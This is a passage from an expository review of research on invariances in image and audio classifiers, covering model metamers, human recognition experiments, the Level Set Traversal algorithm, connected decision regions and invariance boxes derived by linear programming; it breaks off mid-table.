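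Feather and colleagues found the same pattern with sound, in two networks that identify a spoken word. Both begin with a fixed stage that converts the sound wave into a cochleagram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, modelled on the processing in the inner ear. The search started from a noise waveform and adjusted it to match the activations produced by a two-second recording of speech. Twenty people typed the word they heard in the middle of each clip, choosing from 793 possible words. Recognition fell sharply at the late stages, whose metamers sounded like noise.

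Together, these experiments show that late layers of standard networks ignore differences that people rely on to recognise objects and words. The five original vision networks included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark that compares networks with recordings from monkeys' visual areas. A network could therefore score well on that benchmark and still have invariances quite unlike those of human vision.

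### Possible causes

Training with labels was one possible cause, because a network that only has to output "bear" can discard anything that doesn't help it choose the label. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different crops or recoloured copies of the same picture. Some of their intermediate metamers were easier to recognise, but recognition still approached chance at the final stages. Evidently, these networks also learned to ignore many changes besides the ones they were trained to ignore.

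Another possible explanation was texture, which ImageNet networks rely on more than people do. Training on artificially restyled pictures makes networks rely more on shape, but two networks trained this way had metamers just as hard to recognise as those of the ordinary versions.

A third possibility was that people failed to recognise the images only because they contained too much fine-grained noise. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularisers to the search made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they remained far harder than photographs. They were also harder than metamers made from an adversarially trained AlexNet without a regulariser.

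### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training made a larger difference than any of these changes. Feather and colleagues compared standard vision networks with five adversarially trained ones, and in every case people recognised the adversarially trained network's metamers significantly more often. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less reliably than photographs. The test also probably overstates how clear the images were, because with only 16 possible answers, a vague shape can be enough to pick the right icon.

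For the audio networks, training with attacks on the cochleagram improved the metamers more than training with attacks on the sound wave. The cochleagram attacks improved them in every comparison with a standard network, and the sound wave attacks did so in four of five.

Across 26 vision networks, resistance to attack correlated with how often people recognised the final-stage metamers (*ρ* = 0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both measures. When Feather and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained networks that varied widely in their resistance to attack, the correlation fell to 0.31 and was not statistically significant.

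Two modified versions of AlexNet made the difference between adversarial robustness and metamer recognisability clearer. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, which stops fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain, and adds noise to its responses during training. Both networks resisted attacks, including feature adversaries, about equally well and better than the standard AlexNet. But people found LowpassAlexNet's metamers much easier to recognise than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate stages.

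An adversarial attack tests whether the network's answer changes when people see no important difference, while a metamer tests whether people see an important difference when the network's activations stay the same. A network could therefore resist every attack and still give the same activations to a bear and a patch of noise. Adversarial training directly rewards only resistance to attacks, so its benefit for metamers needs a separate explanation, which Feather and colleagues did not find.

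### Recognition by other networks

If the ignored differences were irrelevant to the task, other networks trained on the same task should recognise the metamers easily. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 or from self-supervised networks, but they did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks.

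Feather and colleagues compared human accuracy with the average accuracy of other networks on metamers from 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of audio networks, and found a strong correlation in both cases. A network's late layers therefore seem to ignore many things that neither people nor other networks ignore. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these invariances rather than merely replace them with new ones, because other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often.

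The correlation also has a practical use, since other networks can screen large numbers of metamers before anyone pays people to look at them.

People might also have peculiar invariances. If each person had a private set of indistinguishable images that looked like noise to everyone else, the networks would not be unusual. Nobody can compute a person's metamers in the same way, because the search needs the activations and gradients of the system under study. Feather and colleagues considered this possibility but noted that changes to training and architecture had reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them to that degree.

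Another objection is that the human brain may keep irrelevant information rather than discard it. It may represent an object's pose and identity separately, for example, so that a later process can read off the identity alone. People would then ignore pose when naming an object, even though two poses never produced the same activity at any stage. If so, the metamer experiments still show that the networks discard information people use, but the remedy might be to make networks retain more information rather than to train them to discard different information.

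### How the choice of regulariser changes the result

A search returns only some of the images that match, and a different search might return clearer or stranger ones. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argued that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. They kept the networks and the normalised distance the same and varied only the regulariser, usually matching the layer just before the output. They compared three searches:

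- **No regulariser:** the search only matches the activations, as Feather and colleagues did.
- **Human-leaning regulariser:** the search favours images that make sense to people. In the reported results, it slightly recoloured, rescaled and rotated the image at random and required the activations to match anyway.
- **Adversarial regulariser:** the search matches the activations but also tries to make the image look as different as possible from the reference.

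To score the results, they compared each finished image with the reference and with the noise from which the search started. A network's alignment is the percentage of finished images that look closer to the reference than to the noise. A score of 0% means that every image looked more like the noise, while random choices would give about 50%.

Nanda and colleagues wanted to score many networks, so they mostly replaced human judges with LPIPS. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their activations in the early layers of an ImageNet network, and its developers tuned it to agree with human judgements. Nanda and colleagues averaged the scores from four versions of LPIPS. They also asked people to make the same choices, but only for images made without a regulariser. The table gives percentages for some of the networks.

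| Network and training | People, no regulariser | LPIPS, no regulariser | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 5 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial | 99.5 | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ImageNet VGG16, standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet VGG16, adversarial | 95.5 | 56 | 56 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, adversarial | 99 | 83 | 86 | 1 |
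| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarial | 39 | 0 | 41 | 1 |

The choice of regulariser affects the score. A human-leaning search raised the standard ResNet-50's score from 0% to 16%, and an adversarial search lowered the adversarially trained one's from 51% to 14%. Small differences mean little because the four versions of LPIPS often disagreed. The scores of 51% and 46% each had a spread of more than 30 percentage points.

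The low scores in the last column need more caution, because the adversarial search used LPIPS to push the image away from the reference, and LPIPS then measured how far away it was. Such a search can succeed by exploiting errors in LPIPS as well as by changing what people would see, and no human panel judged these images.

The results without a regulariser give reason to suspect that people would have matched more of the images to the reference than LPIPS did. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people found 99.5% of the images closer to the reference, while LPIPS gave about half that figure. LPIPS scored the adversarially trained networks above the standard ones, as people did, but greatly understated how well the adversarially trained ones performed. However, Nanda and colleagues printed some images from the adversarial search and described them as looking nothing like the reference.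 So the search probably found some invariances that people lack, though we can't tell from the 14% figure how common they are among the images it found.

The human scores are also less favourable than they seem. To count as aligned, an image only had to look more like the reference than like random noise, and a blurred patch with the right colours might do that. Nanda and colleagues therefore also asked people to match each image to one of three photographs. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people were right 99% of the time, and 97% when the three photographs were similar to one another. For the standard ResNet-50, they were right 38% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. These results confirm a large difference between the two networks, but choosing among three photographs is still easier than naming the object without seeing the photograph.

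### What a single metamer can prove

The regulariser experiment affects some of Feather and colleagues' conclusions more than others. Their finding that standard networks have invariances that people lack holds for any choice of regulariser, as long as the activations really match. A single unrecognisable image with matching activations is enough to show that a layer ignores something people need, even if another search would have found a clearer image.

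A recognisable metamer proves much less than an unrecognisable one. The reference image always matches its own activations, so the set of images that match at any given layer contains at least one recognisable picture. A search biased towards images people recognise can find others near it, even if nearly all the remaining matches look like noise. A good score from such a search therefore shows only that recognisable matches exist, which the reference image already establishes.

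Comparisons between networks are the most vulnerable to uneven sampling. The claim that adversarial training makes invariances more human-like rests on samples from each network's pre-images, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not sample these evenly. An adversarially trained network might conceivably have as many unrecognisable matches as a standard one, but gradient descent from noise would be less likely to reach them. The adversarial search was an attempt to find such images. It drove the LPIPS score close to zero for most networks, so its results could not be used to rank them.

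Nanda and colleagues concluded that studies should compare networks without a regulariser. That way, the same simple rule applies to every network, and neither a preference for natural images nor an imperfect measure of visual difference affects the search. But the resulting score describes what one search finds from one kind of starting point, not the share of all matching images that people would recognise.

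A check with random noise as the reference image supports their choice. The human-leaning search failed to reproduce the noise because the regulariser removes fine detail. Searches without a regulariser still produced images that people could match to the reference, although less often than with photographs. For the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, people chose the noise reference over the starting image in 71% or 94% of cases, depending on the kind of noise.

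### Architecture and training data

Without the regulariser, Nanda and colleagues looked for other features of a network that affect its metamers. Architecture sometimes had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained versions of VGG16 and DenseNet-121 classified 48% and 53% of attacked images correctly, but people judged only 39% of VGG16's images to be closer to the reference, compared with 99% of DenseNet-121's. As with the two versions of AlexNet, networks with similar resistance to attack had very different invariances. The large gap between architectures did not appear on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so it also depends on the training data.

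Ordinary data augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of the training pictures, helped some adversarially trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the LPIPS score from 30% to 77%. It did not help standard networks, even in a stronger form. A network can thus learn to ignore many harmless changes and still ignore harmful ones that the augmentation did not include.

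Self-supervised training with both ordinary and adversarial augmentation did best on CIFAR-10. For the early and middle parts of training, it scored higher than the best network trained with labels. Feather and colleagues' self-supervised networks, which had no adversarial augmentation, did poorly, so the adversarial examples seem to matter more than the absence of labels.

### Matching several networks at once

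If a metamer looks strange because of one network's peculiarities, requiring it to match other networks too should make it look less strange. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this with groups of three or four networks. The search took ten gradient steps to match the reference in one network, then ten in the next, and kept cycling through the group. It used layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

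About 25 other networks then classified the images. On average, they gave the expected class to 48% of the early-layer images, 55% of the middle-layer ones and 42% of the late-layer ones. In most earlier experiments, the figure for late layers was below 20%. Groups of standard convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, produced recognisable images even from late layers, but a single one, VGG19, did not.

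The improvement may come from cancelling out each network's peculiarities, or, more simply, from the number of conditions the image has to meet. Matching four layers imposes many more conditions on the same pixels than matching one, so fewer images can satisfy them all, and those that do may have to resemble the reference more closely. Images from the adversarially trained groups did look like close reconstructions of their references. Matching several layers of a single network, with as many activations in total as the group has, could separate the two explanations. If the images were equally clear, the number of conditions would be enough to explain the result.

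The search also had to make large changes to turn noise into a picture that other networks recognise. When it could alter each pixel by no more than 8/255, which is a common limit for attacks and ample for changing a network's answer, the other networks frequently misclassified the results.

Vision transformers, which let every patch of an image influence every other rather than starting with small neighbourhoods, gave a different result. Matching late layers in a group of four standard transformers produced images that looked unnatural and that other networks misclassified. Matching four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified these too. The study suggests that transformers may preserve overall look and texture while losing finer details that other networks rely on.

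That explanation remains untested, and so does the more basic question of whether people could recognise the images. The experiment had no human participants and relied on other networks and nine automatic measures of image quality. Other networks are a reasonable substitute for people as long as their recognition of the images tracks human recognition, as Feather and colleagues found it did. The adversarially trained transformers may be an exception, since their images looked natural to the researchers but the other networks recognised them poorly. Only a test with human participants could show whether people recognise these images.

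### Measuring human metamers directly

All these experiments compute a network's metamers and then ask people about them. They can reveal differences that a network ignores and people notice, but not differences that people ignore and a network detects. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono et al., 2025) introduces a method for exploring what people ignore. A network supplies the directions in which to change an image, and a person's answers determine how far the search goes. Like Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method needs no gradients from the system whose invariances it measures.

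The directions came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kamao and colleagues gave it 1,000 photographs and recorded which features tended to occur together at an early, a middle and a late layer, regardless of their position in the picture. They then used independent component analysis, which splits data into components that vary independently, and kept the three most important components for each layer. Raising or lowering each component gave 18 directions. To move an image along one of these directions, the method adjusts the pixels by gradient descent through the network until the corresponding component has changed by a set amount and the layer's other components are the same as before.

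Eight people took part. In each trial, a participant saw the reference image and the altered one in random order, each for 200 milliseconds, and then a third image identical to one of them. The participant had to say which one it matched. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, so its size converged on the level that people detected about 71% of the time. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees away from where the participant was looking, and each participant completed 1,350 trials over two days.

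People were much less sensitive to changes in the early layer's components. At 4 degrees, they needed a change of about 51 standard deviations (measured for each component across the 1,000 photographs) to tell the images apart, compared with 0.5 for the middle layer and 0.17 for the late one. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the components at different layers account for different shares of the variation between images. Kamao and colleagues therefore also measured how much the images themselves had changed when people could just tell them apart. The early-layer images had changed the most by all four measures, which included contrast and LPIPS.

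Kamao and colleagues concluded that the network's early processing agrees with human vision less well than its later processing, and they kept this conclusion in the 2026 journal version of *MAME*. Feather and colleagues, by contrast, found that metamers became less recognisable towards the late layers. These results can both be true because the experiments measure different kinds of disagreement. A MAME image changes the network's features by design, so a high threshold for an early layer means that the layer responds to a difference that people miss. An unrecognisable metamer from a late layer means that people see a difference that the layer has discarded.

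The experiments also used different tasks. Feather and colleagues asked people to name objects, whereas Kamao and colleagues asked them to detect any difference in images seen briefly and away from the centre of their gaze. The components in MAME ignore where features appear in the picture, so they describe texture better than shape. The 18 directions are also a tiny sample of the ways an image can change. The method can find how far human invariance extends in each direction, but it relies on a network to propose the directions, so it can miss changes that people ignore if the chosen components don't describe them.

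## Moving along a surface of constant confidence

MAME uses a network to propose the directions in which an image changes, but a second photograph can also supply the direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues' Level Set Traversal algorithm starts at one photograph (the source) and moves towards another (the target) while keeping the network's confidence in the source's class high. In their main example, the source is a goose and the target is a Scottish terrier. The search ends at an image that looks like the terrier but that the network labels "goose".

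The search constrains only the probability of the source's class, while a metamer must match every activation in a layer. A successful traversal therefore supports a weaker claim about what the network ignores than a metamer does.

### The algorithm line by line

Let *x* be the current image, which starts as the source, and let *x*ₜ be the target. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the direction to the target, Δ = *x*ₜ − *x*.
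2. Compute *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the source's class, so it falls as confidence rises.
3. Find how much of Δ lies along the gradient: *c* = (*g* · Δ) / ‖*g*‖².
4. Remove that part and move a fraction *η* of what remains, *η*(Δ − *cg*). This step is perpendicular to the gradient, so it leaves the confidence unchanged to first order.
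5. Add a small correction that lowers the loss, changing no pixel value by more than *ε*.
6. If the confidence is now more than *δ* below its value at the source, discard the step and stop. Otherwise, start the next round, up to a maximum of *m* rounds.

For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues set *η* to 0.01, *ε* to 0.002, *δ* to 0.2 and *m* to 400, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The circle example, with its score of *x*₁² + *x*₂², shows one round. The source is (3, 4) and the target is (−4, 3), both of which score 25, and the score is also the loss for the answer "small". Then Δ is (−7, −1), *g* is (6, 8) and *c* is −50/100 = −0.5. Subtracting *cg* = (−3, −4) from Δ leaves (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the gradient. With *η* = 0.1, the search takes the same step as before, to (2.6, 4.3), where the score is 25.25. Moving a tenth of the way straight towards the target would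 have reached (2.3, 3.9), where the score is 20.5.

The correction has to remove the extra 0.25, and its sign is easy to get wrong because the paper writes it in two ways. A small step *u* changes the loss by about *g* · *u*, so a step against the gradient lowers it. Limiting each entry of *εg* to the range from −*ε* to *ε* never changes an entry's sign, so subtracting the result still lowers the loss. The paper's algorithm builds the correction from −*εg* and adds it, while the text builds it from +*εg* and subtracts it. Both versions move against the gradient, but a programmer who mixed them by building the correction from −*εg* and then subtracting it would move along the gradient. In the example, with *ε* = 0.02, the right sign gives (2.58, 4.28) and a score of 24.97, while the wrong sign gives (2.62, 4.32) and a score of 25.53.

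The two versions also differ in how they update the correction. The printed algorithm carries it over from round to round, while the text describes smoothing it with a moving average. In both, part of the correction comes from earlier gradients, so it could fail to lower the loss after a sharp turn.

The algorithm limits how far the confidence can fall but not how far it can rise, so despite its name, it explores a superlevel set (all inputs with at least a given confidence) rather than a surface of constant confidence. The difference hardly matters when the source already has a confidence of 0.99, but it matters for less confident networks.

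### From one pair of photographs to a star

A standard ResNet-50 gave "goose" very high confidence at every image along the path from the goose to the terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues then took five photographs (a goose, a Scottish terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver) and ran the search for all 20 ordered pairs. Each end point looked almost identical to its target, but the network still gave it the source's label with high confidence. The same was true of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although a few of its end points showed faint traces of the source. For example, some of the terrier was still visible in the end point of the search from the terrier to the meerkat.

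They repeated the search with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five random targets for each. The table gives the average results for two versions of ResNet-50 and two of DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Its first two columns give the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the end point and the target over all pixel values, and the largest difference in any single value.

| Network | RMS difference | Largest difference | Confidence at source | Confidence along straight line | Confidence in triangles |
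|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The straight line in the table runs from the source to the end point through blends of the two images. The search can follow a curved path, so it doesn't check these blends, but the confidence usually stayed high along the whole line. The confidence dropped rapidly just beyond the end point.

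A set is star-like if it contains a central point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Confidence stayed high along all the lines from one source to its end points, so Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that the superlevel set contains a star-like part, with the source at its centre and a limb extending towards each target. They suggested that there may be as many limbs as images in all the other classes.

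The search finds a part of the superlevel set that is star-shaped around the source, but the whole set is not. Ordinary targeted attacks also produce images that the network confidently puts in the source's class, and its confidence usually collapses along the straight line from those images to the source.

### Triangles between images

To test how far high confidence extends beyond single lines, Balasubramanian and colleagues formed triangles from a source and two of its end points. They sampled 66 evenly spaced blends from each triangle and measured the confidence in the source's class. For the standard ResNet-50, 51% of the blends had a confidence no more than 0.1 below the source's, and 54% had one no more than 0.3 below. The other 46% were further below. For the adversarially trained version, 79% of the blends were within the 0.1 margin and 88% were within the 0.3 margin.

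They took this as evidence that adversarial training makes networks more insensitive far beyond the small changes used in training. The adversarially trained network's end points were farther from their targets than the standard network's, and triangles that stop short of the targets score higher, but this doesn't seem to account for its average triangle confidence of 0.83. When they stopped the standard network's searches after 100 rounds, its average rose from 0.56 to 0.91. After 200 rounds, its average was only 0.70, even though its end points were farther from the targets than the adversarially trained network's (an RMS difference of 0.052, compared with 0.029).

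The triangle averages also partly repeat the straight-line result. If the 66 blends form a regular grid with 11 along each side, 21 of them lie on the two sides that meet at the source. Excluding these would lower the average to about 0.37 for the standard network and about 0.78 for the adversarially trained one, which would increase the contrast.

The effect of adversarial training varies by architecture. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained convolutional networks stayed within 0.1 of the source's confidence for more than 99% of the blends, compared with 81% for a standard one. But for DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered both the average triangle confidence and the confidence along straight lines.

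High confidence within a triangle can be justified. A blend near the goose's corner still shows mostly a goose, though the centre mixes three photographs equally and has no obvious right answer. The triangles therefore measure the size of the high-confidence region but not how much of it the network gets wrong. This may be why the result is compatible with the finding that people recognise more metamers from adversarially trained networks.

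### Step size, curvature and the choice of target

The search's path is nearly straight. If the search didn't remove the part of each step along the gradient, each round with *η* = 0.01 would leave 99% of the remaining distance to the target, and 100 rounds would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In tests with 500 photographs and the standard ResNet-50, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured average RMS differences from the target of 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. Each figure is about 37% of the one before, so removing the part along the gradient barely slowed the search.

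Small corrections have a large effect. Without corrections (*ε* = 0), the search ended at an average RMS difference of 0.093, and its end points looked visibly different from the targets. Presumably many of these searches lost too much confidence and stopped early. Allowing a correction of just 0.0002 per round reduced the difference to 0.007. So perpendicular steps alone usually didn't take the search all the way to the terrier. It also needed small steps against the loss gradient, which are the steps a targeted attack takes.

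Larger perpendicular steps drift farther off a curved level set, but a search of 100 rounds with *η* = 0.04 still got as close to the target as the default search of 400 rounds. The average confidence along the straight line was 0.993, compared with 0.96 for the default. The shorter search needs a quarter of the computation. The default search took about 102 seconds for 100 images on one graphics processor, roughly four times as long as a 100-step projected gradient descent attack.

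In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) offer a possible reason why curvature does so little harm. They measured the curvature of the decision boundary near photographs for two CIFAR-10 networks and found it almost flat in most directions. They then identified 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve for many different photographs, and calculated the length of a change's component in those directions as a share of its total length. This share was 25% for a random change, at least 60% for an adversarial perturbation, and only about 10% for the difference between two photographs. A search that heads for another photograph therefore mostly avoids the curved directions. These measurements come from small networks and from points on the boundary, so they don't show how much the level sets curve along a traversal of ImageNet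 photographs.

The target determines which of the many perpendicular directions the search follows. In the circle example, the search could not start with a target of (6, 8), because the direction to that target lies entirely along the gradient. Such an alignment is very unlikely among photographs with 150,528 pixel values.

The target also limits what the search can find. A successful search aimed at a terrier photograph ends near that photograph, so the results can't show what a typical member of the superlevel set looks like. Fawzi and colleagues also perturbed images of random noise until a network put them in the same class as a chosen photograph, and they could always connect the two by a path that stayed in the class. A region that extends towards every kind of object may therefore extend towards noise just as readily.

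### One image, two reference inputs

Like a feature adversary, the image that looks like a terrier and gets the label "goose" is also an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues had already made the general argument behind this observation. Let *D* be the classifier, *o* the oracle and *x*\* the final image. If *x*₁ is the terrier photograph and *x*₂ the goose photograph, two descriptions of *x*\* are true at once:

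| | Compared with the terrier, *x*₁ | Compared with the goose, *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | Changes: *D*(*x*\*) ≠ *D*(*x*₁) | Stays the same: *D*(*x*\*) = *D*(*x*₂) |
| Right answer | Stays the same: *o*(*x*\*) = *o*(*x*₁) | Changes: *o*(*x*\*) ≠ *o*(*x*₂) |
| Usual size of the change | Small | Large |
| Description | Adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |

The image and the network's mistake are the same in both columns, and only the reference input differs. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the equivalence holds only if the size of the change is unlimited, because the distance from the goose far exceeds the usual limits on attacks.

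For the standard ResNet-50, the results fit the description of an attack well. The end points differ from the terrier photographs and other targets by about 2 grey levels out of 255 on average (RMS). The most altered pixel value differs by about 12, compared with the common attack limit of 8. The network labels the unaltered terrier photograph correctly, so removing this faint difference restores the right answer.

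The network is invariant to replacing the goose with a terrier and adding the faint pattern together, but not to the replacement alone. It would therefore be misleading to say that the network ignores the difference between a goose and a terrier. Similarly, a score of *x*₁ + *x*₂ stays the same when the first input rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, but it depends on both inputs.

Calling the end points attacks fits less well for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its training covered changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel value, but the most altered value in its end points differs from the target's by about 190 levels. Resistance to small attacks can't rule out such images. If people still see the target's class in these images, the images are evidence of an invariance that a test limited to small changes would miss. Balasubramanian and colleagues judged the images by eye and with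 measures such as LPIPS, but didn't use a panel of human judges. Whether people would see the target's class is least certain for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose end points have visible traces of the source.

### What the connected path adds

A targeted attack on the terrier photograph finds a nearby image labelled "goose", but it doesn't show how that image relates to photographs of geese. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared ordinary targeted attacks with their own method on 1,000 pairs of images, using the standard ResNet-50. Along the straight line from an attack's result to a real photograph of the class it targeted, the median confidence in that class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. Along the lines from their own method's end points to the source photographs, it stayed near 1.

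Vrabel and colleagues found a similar difference for ordinary attacks on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. They measured the highest loss along straight lines between 5,000 pairs of images. It averaged 5.82 when one image was an attack's result and 2.27 when both were unaltered photographs of the class, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.3% and 10%. But they could connect an attack's result to a real photograph at low loss by bending the line around the peaks. This path needed more segments than a path between two photographs.

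Ordinary adversarial examples therefore don't sit in isolated pockets of the class. Fawzi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an older ImageNet network, CaffeNet. When the straight line between two images left the class, they moved its midpoint back into the class with the smallest change they could find, then did the same for each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs they tried with adversarially perturbed images.

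A traversal's end point is distinctive because the path to it is straight. Straight paths are common between real photographs of the same class. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that a random blend of two photographs from the same ImageNet class stays in that class about 80% of the time, and *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified pictures of ships stayed in the "ship" class. In this respect, an image that looks like a terrier is connected to the goose photograph much as another goose photograph would be. This is probably because the search collects its corrections while passing through blends of the two images, so the final pattern works for the blends as well as for the end point.

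Vrabel and colleagues built a detector that looks for a peak in the loss between a suspicious image and a stored photograph of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it was right 93.7% of the time for the advanced Carlini–Wagner attack. A traversal's end point has no such peak on the line to its source, so it might escape detection if the stored photograph were the source or a similar image, though this has not been tested.

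A connected path is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Vrabel and colleagues also connected two synthetic images in a ResNet-18 with random weights, using four straight segments on which the loss stayed below 0.001. They suspect that such paths exist mainly because the input space has so many dimensions. They picture the space as filled with tiny cubes, each with some chance of producing a given output. A cube has more neighbours in higher dimensions, so an unbroken chain of cubes with that output becomes more likely. They present this argument as a conjecture. It assumes that neighbouring cubes have independent outputs, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but they expect the real similarity between neighbours to make connections even more likely.

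A more demanding test is whether one path can be smoothly deformed into another without leaving the class. Two paths between the same images form a loop, and if the class has a hole inside that loop, no such deformation exists. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, with each loop passing through four photographs that had the same predicted label. Swaminathan and Akgün tried to fill each loop with a surface of small patches. Whenever a new corner of a patch had the wrong label, they moved it back into the class with steps like those of an adversarial attack.

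The procedure succeeded with all 6,000 loops, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel value. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed when the hole's radius was at least that resolution, but it missed holes with a radius of half the resolution or less. It checks only sampled points, so it can't prove that the whole surface stays in the class.

Unlike the existence of a path, the ease of filling loops depended on training. On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. They had to adjust the untrained networks' logits to stop them giving almost every image the same label, so training may not be the only cause of the difference. The loops also ran through photographs rather than traversal end points, so it is still unknown whether a loop that includes a terrier-like "goose" can be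 filled.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and produce a text answer. Nobody appears to have applied Level Set Traversal to them yet. In principle, the method could use the probability of a fixed answer in place of a class probability, because that probability also has a gradient with respect to the pixels.

Such a search first requires a choice of what to keep constant, such as the model's answer or an estimate of its confidence. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on four vision-language models, including Gemma-3-12B, that is meant to keep the answer the same while changing a separate estimate of how likely it is to be correct. The attack uses gradient steps to alter the image, lowering the estimate when the answer is right and raising it when the answer is wrong. Images that produce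 the same answer can therefore produce different confidence estimates, so a search that preserved the answer would explore a different set of images from one that preserved the estimate.

Simpler tests already suggest that these models sometimes ignore what an image shows. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three models, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, all answered wrongly with a confidence above 0.99. Some answers denied that a visible object was there, and others got a colour wrong. Removing the relevant part of the image didn't change the answers. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. They do avoid one ambiguity of the terrier labelled "goose", because deleting part of an image doesn't add a faint pattern designed to keep the answer the same.

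## The largest box of harmless changes around one input

Hara and colleagues wanted to know how far each pixel can move while the others are free to move as well, which individual inputs such as metamers and traversals don't show. They looked for an interval for each feature such that the network's answer stays the same as long as every feature lies within its interval. Together, the intervals form a box around the reference input. The narrower a feature's interval, the more that feature should matter to the answer. The widths therefore give an invariance map, which describes how much change the model tolerates in each feature.

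A harmless box is a stronger result than a harmless path because every combination of changes inside the box is harmless. For the same reason, the box leaves out changes that are harmless only when features move together. Suppose a model keeps its answer as long as *x*₁ + *x*₂ stays within 0.1 of its current value. The two inputs can move any distance in opposite directions if they move equally, but in a harmless box their maximum increases can total only 0.1.

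### From infinitely many conditions to a linear programme

Let *u*ᵢ be how far feature *i* may decrease and *v*ᵢ how far it may increase. The box contains every change *r* whose *i*th entry lies between −*u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ for all *i*. Hara and colleagues maximise the total width, Σ(*u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ), while requiring the network to predict the original class *c* for every change in the box.

A box contains infinitely many changes, so this problem has infinitely many constraints. Hara and colleagues turned it into a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and finitely many linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. The derivation has four steps:

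1. Replace each class score with its first-order approximation, *f*ⱼ(*x* + *r*) ≈ *f*ⱼ(*x*) + ∇*f*ⱼ(*x*) · *r*. This is accurate only near *x*, so cap every *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ at a small number *δ*.
2. Compare class *c* with each rival class *j*. Let *g*ⱼ = *f*c(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*) be the margin, and let *h*ⱼ = ∇*f*ⱼ(*x*) − ∇*f*c(*x*) be the rate at which the rival gains on *c*. The answer stays the same if *h*ⱼ · *r* ≤ *g*ⱼ for every rival.
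3. Find the worst change in the box. Each feature adds *h*ⱼᵢ*r*ᵢ to the rival's gain, so the worst value of *r*ᵢ is *v*ᵢ if *h*ⱼᵢ is positive and −*u*ᵢ if it is negative.
4. Require the margin to cover this worst change.

The resulting programme maximises Σ(*u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ) subject to 0 ≤ *u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ ≤ *δ* and, for every rival *j*:

Σ (over *h*ⱼᵢ > 0) *h*ⱼᵢ*v*ᵢ + Σ (over *h*ⱼᵢ < 0) |*h*ⱼᵢ|*u*ᵢ ≤ *g*ⱼ

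For an ImageNet classifier, 999 such inequalities replace the infinitely many constraints.

### Full width for a feature the model uses

Widening an interval uses up more of the margin when the feature has a larger weight. Suppose there is one rival, the margin is 1, the entries of *h* are (2, 0.5, 0) and the cap is 1. Lowering a feature never reduces the margin, so all three features may fall by 1. The rises have to satisfy 2*v*₁ + 0.5*v*₂ ≤ 1. Raising the second feature uses less of the margin per unit than raising the first, so the solution raises the second to the cap, which uses 0.5. The remaining 0.5 lets the first feature rise by 0.25.

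| Feature | Weight | Allowed fall | Allowed rise | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
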